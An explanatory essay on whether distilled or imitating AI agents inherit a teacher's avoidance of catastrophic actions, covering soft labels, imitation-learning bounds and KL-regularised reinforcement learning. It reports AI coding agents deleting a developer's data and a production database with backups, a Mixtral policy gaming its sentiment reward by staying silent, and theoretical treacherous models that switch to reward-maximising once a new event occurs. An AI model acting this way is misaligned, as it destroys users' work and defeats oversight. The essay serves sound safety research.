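# Does a student trained on a teacher's full scores learn what the teacher avoids?

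## What the student is shown, and what it means to avoid an action

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It goes back to work on model compression in 2006, when Rich Caruana and his collaborators replaced a large collection of models with a single small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation. Developers mostly use it to get a model that needs less computation to run. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, also describe using it to combine several specialist models in one and to teach a model behaviour that at first requires extra context. Imitation learning in robotics is closely related, though the teacher is often a person. Its simplest method is behavioural cloning,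 which is supervised training on the actions the demonstrator took.

Studies of distillation usually measure how well the student performs. But a good teacher also avoids many actions, and avoiding some of them matters more than anything it does. Whether the student learns to avoid them too may depend on which of the teacher's outputs it trains on.

### Four signals from one decision

Suppose an AI agent on a company's server has to free space on a full disk. It can choose among four commands: clear the temporary cache, compress the old log files, delete the backups, or wipe a storage volume with an unfamiliar name that another team has attached to the server. The teacher clears the cache.

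Real agents have taken more harmful actions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a Claude model testing a cleanup script deleted a developer's entire data folder and a week of work, 700 GB in total. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident that put a rental management platform out of service for 30 hours.

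The least a student can receive is a hard label, which shows only the option the teacher chose or sampled. In the disk case the hard label is "clear the cache", which trainers encode as a 1 for that command and a 0 for each of the others. Often nothing more is available, as when the teacher is behind a commercial interface that does not expose the full distribution (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*).

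A soft label gives the teacher's probability for all four commands. It therefore includes the relative probabilities of the options the teacher does not choose. Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation*, and many others call the information in these probabilities dark knowledge. Some trainers store only the K highest probabilities, so a command that the teacher almost never issues can be left out. They then drop the other probabilities, rescale the ones they kept, or combine the others into a single entry, as Song and Zheng describe.

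Logits are the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The network produces one logit for each command, which can be any real number.

The value vector is a different kind of object. It lists an action value, or Q-value, for every command: the expected total future reward of taking that action now and following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) afterwards. In symbols,

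$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a,\;\pi\Big]$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, $r$ the reward at each step and $\gamma$ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For the disk, the value of deleting the backups would include the day, months later, when somebody needs them.

One teacher can supply several of these signals. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) stored a value vector for each moment of play from networks that played Atari games. They built three training targets from these vectors: the best action alone, a set of probabilities, and the values themselves.

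A language model chooses among tokens, which are fragments of text, and its situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. An action such as a deletion command spans several tokens, so its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it.

### From scores to training losses

The softmax function converts scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

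The softmax function gives every option a positive probability, and options with higher scores get higher probabilities. The temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the teacher was nearly certain of most answers. Rusu and colleagues used 0.01 to sharpen the distribution, because the values of different moves in an Atari game are often almost equal.

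Softmax preserves the gaps between scores but discards their overall level, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This loss of level matters for action values but hardly matters for the logits of a network trained through a softmax, since their level never affected its output. With action values, a situation in which every command is harmless can yield the same probabilities as one in which every command is a disaster, if the gaps are the same. The logits can be recovered up to a constant by taking logarithms of the full soft label, if it is precise enough. Soft labels and logits therefore hold nearly the same information, and the practical difference between them is the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

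The usual loss is cross-entropy. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's,

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

This is the average surprise of an observer who expects actions to follow the student's probabilities but sees actions drawn from the teacher's. With a hard label, the sum reduces to one term, $-\log q(a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the labeled action.

KL divergence subtracts the teacher's own unpredictability, its entropy $H(p)$:

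$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}=H(p,q)-H(p)$$

KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The blog post *Cross entropy and KL divergence* gives an example with a target distribution of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A uniform guess has a cross-entropy of 2.32 bits, and a closer guess has 2.16. Subtracting the target's entropy of 2.12 bits gives KL divergences of 0.20 and 0.04. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises KL divergence.

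If the teacher samples its actions, the hard-label loss averaged over many samples equals the cross-entropy with the soft label. Wang and colleagues add that this holds only on average, so with finite data and a student of limited size, the two kinds of label can lead to different students.

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, with the teacher's distribution first, is the forward KL, which weights each action by the teacher's probability for it. Reverse KL puts the student first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, and penalises the student for placing probability on actions that have low probability under the teacher.

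A trainer can also minimise the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's scores, $\sum_i (z_i^{\text{teacher}}-z_i^{\text{student}})^2$, without converting them to probabilities. An error of a given size adds the same amount to this loss, however improbable the option is. Caruana's group did this with logits, and Rusu and colleagues did it with value vectors. The term "logits distillation" can mislead, because in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) it means a KL loss on probabilities computed from the logits rather than a squared-difference loss.

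None of these losses determines which situations the student trains on. Usually, those situations come from the teacher's own runs or from a fixed collection of text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead scores the situations or text that the student produces. This is possible because a teacher network can compute its targets for any situation, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

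### Three reasons for not acting

The teacher in the disk example leaves three commands unused, each for its own reason.

Clearing the cache worked slightly better than compressing the logs would have, but on another day the reverse might have been true.

The teacher has evaluated deleting the backups and rated it terrible. Such a low rating of an evaluated action is a dispreference.

A human administrator may never have considered wiping the unfamiliar volume because they didn't notice it was there. A network can't overlook an option this way, because it computes a score for every option in its output layer. For a network, "never considered" means that nothing in its training was relevant to that action in that kind of situation, and the score is a by-product of learning other things.

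The hard label is 1 for the cache and 0 for the other three actions, so it doesn't distinguish the near miss, the catastrophe and the blank. Under the gradient formula in Hinton and colleagues, training on a hard label at temperature 1 lowers the student's logit for each unchosen action in proportion to the probability the student currently gives it, regardless of the teacher's score for that action. If the teacher samples its actions and the same situation recurs many times, log compression will occasionally appear in the data. The other two commands will both stay absent, one because the teacher has learned to avoid it and the other because the teacher has learned nothing about it.

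Economists face this problem in studying consumer choice. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) observes that a product may be unpopular because buyers rate it poorly or because they never notice it. The paper assumes that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options they consider. So if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person must have noticed that option and liked it less than the one they originally chose. But if the choice stays the same, the person may or may not have noticed the option. If "delete the backups" is removed from the menu, for example, the teacher will almost certainly still clear the cache, whether it had rejected deletion or overlooked it.

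A learner can go badly wrong if it assumes that someone rejected an option they never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated a robot that infers what a person wants from the route they take across a grid with patches of lava. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, which left out a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had considered this route and turned it down. It therefore formed badly wrong beliefs about the person's aims and planned worse than it would have with the right assumption. In the most extreme cases, such a robot's beliefs move towards the opposite of the true preferences. These were toy environments, however, and in trials with randomly drawn sets of options the median loss from such mistakes was zero. The typical mistake did no harm,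 and the average loss came from a few bad cases.

### Three tests of transmission

"The student has learned to avoid the action" can mean at least three things, and a student may satisfy one and fail another.

The ranking test checks whether the student scores the dangerous action below the acceptable ones. In the disk example, the student should give deleting the backups a lower logit or value than either clearing the cache or compressing the logs.

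The rate test measures whether the student takes the dangerous action as rarely as the teacher does. Two students can both rank deleting the backups last while one does it a thousand times as often as the other. For an agent that samples its actions and makes many decisions a day, that difference can determine whether it deletes the backups within a year.

The new-situation test measures whether the student still avoids the action in situations that were not in its training: another operating system, backups in a folder with an uninformative name, or a cleanup left half-finished by the student's own earlier mistake.

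The standard measures of distillation are poor substitutes for these tests. The most common is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which teacher and student give their highest score to the same option. A student can match the teacher's top choice of clearing the cache every time and still score the backups option quite differently. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) also reports the average KL divergence, which is sensitive to every option but combines them all into a single number. The paper's experiments give a reason not to assume that transmission succeeds. On a simple digit-recognition task, the student matched the teacher's top answer more than 99% of the time, but on a harder image task agreement stayed far below that, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher.

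A student's performance is also no guide to how closely it matches its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that, on mathematical reasoning, a student's accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with its agreement with the teacher.

A student may also pass all three tests for reasons unrelated to its teacher. For instance, its earlier training may have already taught it to leave backups alone. Stanton and colleagues handled a similar problem by distilling a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and comparing the two students. For avoidance, the natural comparison is with a student whose teacher lacks the dispreference.

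### Four positions

Researchers and developers can take four positions on what a student needs in order to acquire its teacher's avoidances.

- Copied choices are enough. A student that puts nearly all its probability on what the teacher does has little left for anything else, so it will also leave undone what the teacher leaves undone, whatever the teacher's reasons were.  On this view the way to a safer student is more demonstrations and a closer fit to them.
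- Full probabilities carry the rejections. The probability that a teacher gives to an action it does not take reflects its assessment of that action, and a student that trains on the whole distribution receives this assessment together with the choice. Hard labels throw it away.
- The size of the harm must be taught. Probabilities express how readily the teacher would take an action and leave out what the action would cost, so an imperfect student cannot tell which of its errors it can afford. Training should therefore use action values, or weight each error by the damage it would do.
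- Bad actions must be labelled as bad. A student learns to avoid an action reliably only from examples that contain the action and mark it as wrong. Records of good conduct, however detailed the scores attached to them, do not replace such examples.

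## The case that copying the teacher's choices is enough

If copying the teacher's choices is enough, nobody has to list the dangerous actions or explain what is wrong with them. In the disk example, a student that gives clearing the cache a probability of 0.999 has only 0.001 left for the other three commands. Similarly, a network trained on records of chess games learns to play mostly legal moves, though its training data contain no illegal ones.

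Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. They examine six arguments that an advanced imitator would do this anyway, and reject them all. One, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that an advanced imitator could tell the two apart, because even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee the result.

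But people have never had the option of total control, so the fact that nobody has taken it is weak evidence that they would refuse it. The administrator who never noticed the unfamiliar volume is a small example of the same problem.

### A bound on the student's catastrophes

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let an episode $\tau$ be everything that happens in one run of a task, and let $P_T(\tau)$ and $P_S(\tau)$ be its probabilities when the teacher acts and when the student acts. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

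$$d=\tfrac12\sum_\tau |P_S(\tau)-P_T(\tau)|=\sum_{\tau:\,P_S(\tau)>P_T(\tau)}\big(P_S(\tau)-P_T(\tau)\big)$$

The two sums are equal because each distribution adds up to 1, so whatever the student gains on some episodes it loses on others. Now let $C$ be the set of episodes that contain a catastrophe. Then

$$P_S(C)-P_T(C)=\sum_{\tau\in C}\big(P_S(\tau)-P_T(\tau)\big)\le d$$

because the sum over $C$ can't exceed the sum of all the positive differences. The student's chance of a catastrophe is therefore at most the teacher's chance plus $d$. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use a similar inequality for any score between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of a generated text.

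The bound covers every possible $C$, so nobody needs to decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe. Its weakness is that $d$ adds to the teacher's rate instead of multiplying it. A student with a $d$ of 0.01 is a close copy by most standards, but if the teacher deletes the backups in one episode in a million, the bound still allows the student to delete them in about one in a hundred, 10,000 times as often. A student can reach this rate because total variation gives a deleted backup and a harmless swap of two commands the same weight.

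The distance $d$ also tends to grow with the length of the task. If the student's choice at each step differs from the teacher's by $\varepsilon$ on average in the situations the teacher meets, $d$ can reach $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps. To guarantee a $d$ of at most 0.01 over 100 commands, $\varepsilon$ has to be at most 0.0001.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can limit how far it departs from the demonstrator, as long as the demonstrator stays available to answer questions. The environment never resets, so the imitator can't learn from a disaster and start again.

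The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action it then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives:

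$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{kept}}\pi'(a)$$

These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In the disk example, three kept models might give these numbers:

| | Clear cache | Compress logs | Delete backups | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
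| Model C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Imitator | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A gives deletion a probability of 0.20, but Model C gives it zero, so the imitator never deletes the backups on its own initiative. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. Even counting the answers to its questions, the imitator is then at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action at any step, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

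Over a long life, small excesses can build up. The main safety theorem limits them for any bad event $B$ in the first $t$ steps. Write $P_d(B)$ for its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout, $|A|$ for the number of actions and $w$ for the prior weight of the true model. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator while the true model stays among those kept is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27P_d(B)}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

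This bound goes to zero as $P_d(B)$ does, but very slowly. With four actions, a prior weight of one half and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, $s$ is 1.92 million. Even for a single step, the formula then gives a bound below 1 only for events with a probability under about $10^{-54}$. The doubling argument gives a far stronger bound in that case. The true model also has a chance of up to $\alpha/w$ of dropping out at some point. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces that chance but makes the imitator ask more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum, so questions become rarer over time.

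The theorem requires the list of models to include the true demonstrator, and the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The designer also has to set $\alpha$ well below a prior weight that they can only estimate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the first condition is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. Their toy example met all the conditions. In it, an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client quit.

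Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and other researchers there questioned how far it would apply to real systems. Paul Christiano asked about wrong models that imitate perfectly until a moment they select. His concern was that each question to the teacher might eliminate only one such model, and there could be around $2^{100}$ of them if they take 100 fewer bits to specify than the true model. Cohen replied that many wrong models would fail early and together. He also expected a treacherous model to be longer than an honest one, because it has to compute the honest answer and then determine when to depart from it.

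Evan Hubinger pointed out that developers train neural networks by local search, not by weighing a population of models. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that several networks trained from different random starts could stand in for that population. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake.

### How much a clean record proves

Most students learn from a fixed set of demonstrations and have no demonstrator to ask. Suppose 10,000 recorded cleanups include no deleted backups. If the true rate of deletion is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000, so with 95% confidence the record rules out only higher rates. This is an example of the "rule of three", which sets an upper limit of $3/n$ on the rate of an event after $n$ cases without one. *Probability of adverse events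 that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. An agent that did 1,000 cleanups a day and deleted backups at the highest rate consistent with the record would do so about twice a week.

The relevant $n$ can be much smaller than the number of demonstrations. If only 200 of the 10,000 cleanups took place on a disk that held backups, the upper limit on the rate for such disks is 1.5 in 100. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need 3 million clean records of cleanups on such disks.

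The rule of three uses only the number of demonstrations, but a student also generalises from one situation to another. Theorists have worked out how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needs with and without generalisation.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied a student that learns what to do in each situation separately. With $|\mathcal S|$ possible situations, $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each and up to one point of reward per step, a student copying a deterministic teacher falls short of the teacher's total reward by at most about $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. In the worst case, no method does better by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the teacher during its own $N$ episodes. The losses come from situations that never appear in the data, where the student has to guess. The factor is $H^2$ because a mistake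 can happen at any of the $H$ steps and can lead the student into unfamiliar situations, where it can lose reward on all the remaining steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave copying a much better guarantee. They analysed students that use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks do, and that train with the hard-label loss $-\log q(a^*)$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the student could learn, and assume that it contains the teacher's. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, after $n$ demonstrations,

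$$\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P_S(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_T(\tau)}\right)^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which also measures how far apart two distributions are. The episode's length doesn't appear on the right side. If the total reward for an episode has a fixed range, the shortfall in reward shrinks like $1/n$ for a deterministic teacher and generally like $1/\sqrt n$ for one that randomises. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the student worse.

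The inequality gives a stronger result for an event that the teacher never causes. Every episode in $C$ has $P_T(\tau)=0$, so its term in the sum is $P_S(\tau)$. The student's chance of the catastrophe is therefore at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, whether or not the teacher randomises. This is the best mathematical support for the view that copied choices are enough. With a billion candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the limit is about 47 in 10,000. That is roughly 16 times the limit from the rule of three, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 47 million demonstrations. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real student may do far better.

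The guarantee applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover the new-situation test. It also assumes that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, which is doubtful when a small model learns from a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without this assumption the error can again grow with the length of the sequence, even if the student can represent a policy nearly as good as the teacher's. No loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid this in general. Even a student that can represent its teacher's policy may not learn to match it, as Stanton and colleagues found with image classifiers that shared the same architecture.

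Teachers also make mistakes, and one that makes a random error in 1% of its steps completes 1,000 steps without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student learning from recordings of such a teacher can need exponentially more recordings as episodes get longer to perform as well as the teacher would without the errors.

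### When actions are continuous

A robot arm or a steering wheel takes real-valued commands, and a student will almost never match the teacher's number exactly. If both policies are deterministic and the student's angle is always off by a thousandth of a degree, the two never take the same action, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the bound on catastrophes is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that the choice of distance is only part of the problem. In some systems where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast and the teacher is smooth and deterministic, any smooth, deterministic student makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their proof, the student could be in either of two systems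 that are indistinguishable from the data, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

The result does not apply to students that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or to some that randomise in more complex ways, such as diffusion policies. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also help. The general difficulty is that fitting the teacher's runs guarantees a match only near those runs (*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, 2025).

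### When the student is then optimised for reward

Developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. They may add a penalty for KL divergence from the original imitator to keep its behaviour similar. This penalty should preserve any avoidances the imitator has inherited from the teacher, though Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may not.

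Suppose the teacher never deletes the backups and the imitator does so with probability 0.001. The imitator is a nearly perfect copy, because its forward KL from the teacher is only about 0.001 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). But a new policy that always deletes the backups has a KL divergence of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, compared with an infinite divergence from the teacher. Imitation training leaves small probabilities on actions the teacher would never take, and an optimiser can find these actions and make them more likely.

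The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose prior covers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any model that fits the data, there is a second one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and then maximises reward. This second program is longer by only the few bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch. Both programs make the same predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data cannot favour either. The imitator must therefore keep some probability on the reward-maximising behaviour. A policy trained for reward can wait for the event and then switch, and its total KL divergence from the imitator is roughly the number of extra bits. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

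Cohen and colleagues also trained the language model Mixtral to play a schoolteacher talking to a pupil, rewarding it when the pupil's replies had positive sentiment. The original Mixtral played the pupil and also served as the imitator. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the schoolteacher learned to say nothing, because the pupil's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of the budget early on, after which staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, it also moved toward silence, but less completely. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original Mixtral's over the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time.

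With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a pupil with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy moved further from human behaviour than from the imitator.

A limit on total variation would be worse than a limit on KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, even when the imitator is perfect, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely. If the limit is $d$, the student's chance of a catastrophe still can't exceed the teacher's by more than $d$. Ordinary imitation doesn't push the student to use all of that margin on catastrophes, but optimising a reward does if catastrophes score highly.

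These results are compatible with the case for plain imitation. An imitator that gives a disastrous action a tiny probability will rarely take it unless something selects for it. The theorem also describes an idealised learner that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak to show the full failure. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader argued that a system able to extrapolate reward to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another thought that reward extends further than normal behaviour does, since one might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it were ones no human would take.

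Cohen and colleagues propose penalising departures from the cautious imitator of 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it has kept. If the true model is among them, this penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator's real policy, and it is infinite for anything the demonstrator would never do. But exact computation is infeasible, and the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead describes making the reward itself cautious about unfamiliar outputs. With that reward, the language model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

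## The case that soft labels carry the teacher's rejections

A record of 10,000 cleanups with no deleted backups rules out only deletion rates above about 3 in 10,000, because each entry shows only which of the four commands the teacher ran. A soft label also gives the teacher's probability for every command. If the teacher would delete the backups one time in a million, the label for every cleanup includes that probability, even though no deletion takes place.

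At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss changes the student's logit for option $i$ in proportion to $p_i-q_i$, where $p_i$ is the target and $q_i$ is the student's current probability. Suppose the teacher gives log compression a probability of 0.2 and backup deletion one in a million, and the student currently gives both 0.1. The soft label raises the student's logit for compression and lowers its logit for deletion. The hard label, with a target of 0 for each, would lower both equally.

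### What the small probabilities contain

Hinton and colleagues argued that a classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers show how it generalises. A model that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The network learned this ordering without being given it, as a side effect of learning to tell the classes apart.

The ordering also varies from image to image. The teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The soft labels therefore distinguish 2s that look like 3s from 2s that look like 7s. Probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy, which is why Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature.

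"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network, trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large network's soft labels, it made 74, closing about nine tenths of the gap. The smaller network was never trained on shifted images, so the soft labels seem to have passed on some of what the large network had learned from them. But the smaller network had no other protection against overfitting, and part of the gain may have come just from the softer targets.

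### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 images of a 3, so it got about 87% of them right. Most of the errors came from its bias for 3, a constant the network adds to the logit for 3 whatever the image. With no 3s in the training images, the targets for 3 were nearly always low, and the bias ended up much too low. Raising it by 3.5 cut the errors on 3s to 14, so the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. Errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

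In a harsher version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s and got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering its biases for those two digits by 7.6 reduced this to 13.2%.

The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's scores on other digits, but it had the wrong base rate for 3s. Adding 3.5 to a logit multiplies the odds of that answer by about 33, and a change of 7.6 shifts the odds by a factor of about 2,000. A distilled agent with errors of this size could rank the dangerous action last in nearly every situation and still take it far more often than its teacher.

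The omitted class could also be a safe action. Suppose the disk agent's training data contain no situations in which the teacher stops to ask an administrator. As with the missing 3s, the student might recognise such situations and still ask too rarely. Hinton and colleagues could correct the bias because they had a test set with 3s in it, and they chose the correction that worked best on that set. A developer would likewise need examples of the situations missing from the training data.

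### Does it matter which rejected option gets which probability?

If soft labels help because they contain the teacher's score for each rejected option, scrambling those scores should remove the benefit. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested this on students with the same architecture as their teachers. Such students often outperform their teachers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the average error was 17.5% for four teachers and 16.5% for students trained on their soft labels.

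The researchers then randomly shuffled each teacher's probabilities among all the options except its top choice. The average error was 17.1%, so about two fifths of the gain remained. They also trained students on the correct labels alone, giving more weight to images on which the teacher was confident. This helped two of the four networks, made no difference to the third and hurt the fourth.

So most of the gain came from matching the probabilities to the right options, but that was only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The same shuffle might do far more harm to avoidance, for example by teaching a student of the disk agent to delete the backups as often as its teacher compresses the logs. Accuracy would not reveal this because it depends only on the top answer.

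Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, separated the possible sources of the benefit more finely. One is label smoothing, which takes a small share of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes, without needing a teacher. They also built artificial soft labels that kept only part of the teacher's information. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

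| Training target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Similarities between classes | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Teacher's confidence in the correct class | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Similarities and confidence together | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full soft label | 75.94 | 77.49 |
| Highest probabilities, with the rest evened out | 76.17 | 77.85 |

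Label smoothing alone gave about two fifths of the gain from the full soft label. Labels that kept only the teacher's confidence in the correct class gave three quarters of that gain on CIFAR-100 and more than half on ImageNet, although they treated all wrong classes alike.

Tang and colleagues got the best results by keeping the teacher's 25 highest probabilities on CIFAR-100, or 500 on ImageNet, and spreading the remainder evenly over the other classes. They concluded that the lowest probabilities are mostly noise. For an agent, the teacher's firmest rejections are likely to be among those low probabilities. Evening them out raises the standard measure of success even though it gives a catastrophic command the same probability as many irrelevant ones.

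### The rival explanation

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) makes the strongest claim for the softness of the targets. In its experiments, a poorly trained teacher improved a student that was much more accurate than the teacher, and students could improve their own teachers. The paper describes distillation as a learned form of label smoothing and argues that this regularising effect, which discourages overfitting, matters at least as much as information about similar classes. A version with no teacher raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.65%. If regularisation were the whole explanation, soft labels could make students better without passing on any rejections.

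Later results are evidence against fully equating distillation with label smoothing. Label smoothing pushes a model towards less certain predictions, but *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) found that distillation can make a student more certain.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained language models on a mixture of real text and teachers' probabilities for each next token. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained from a teacher of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and even from a teacher less than half its size trained on less text. These gains fit the regularisation account. But the content of the probabilities also matters, because the least trained of the small teachers made the student worse on every measure, and better teachers generally helped more, until the benefit levelled off or reversed.

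### A teacher whose rejections have been flattened

Using label smoothing to train the teacher itself provides a more direct test. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared two teachers on handwritten digits. The teacher trained on hard labels had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. The teacher trained with label smoothing did slightly better, at 0.59%, but its student did much worse, at 0.91%.

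Label smoothing rewards a teacher for giving all the wrong answers the same probability. Müller and colleagues plotted networks' internal representations and found that, with smoothing, images of one class bunch tightly together at nearly equal distances from every other class. Without it, a network places some pictures of poodles closer than others to the pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing almost erases these differences, so the teacher's labels contain much less information about the wrong answers, even though it still gives the right ones.

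In the disk example, smoothing with a share of 0.1 over four commands sets a target of 0.925 for clearing the cache and 0.025 for each of the others. A teacher that fitted these targets exactly would delete the backups one time in 40, and so would a student that copied it exactly. Soft labels can carry a rejection only if the teacher's scores still reflect it after training.

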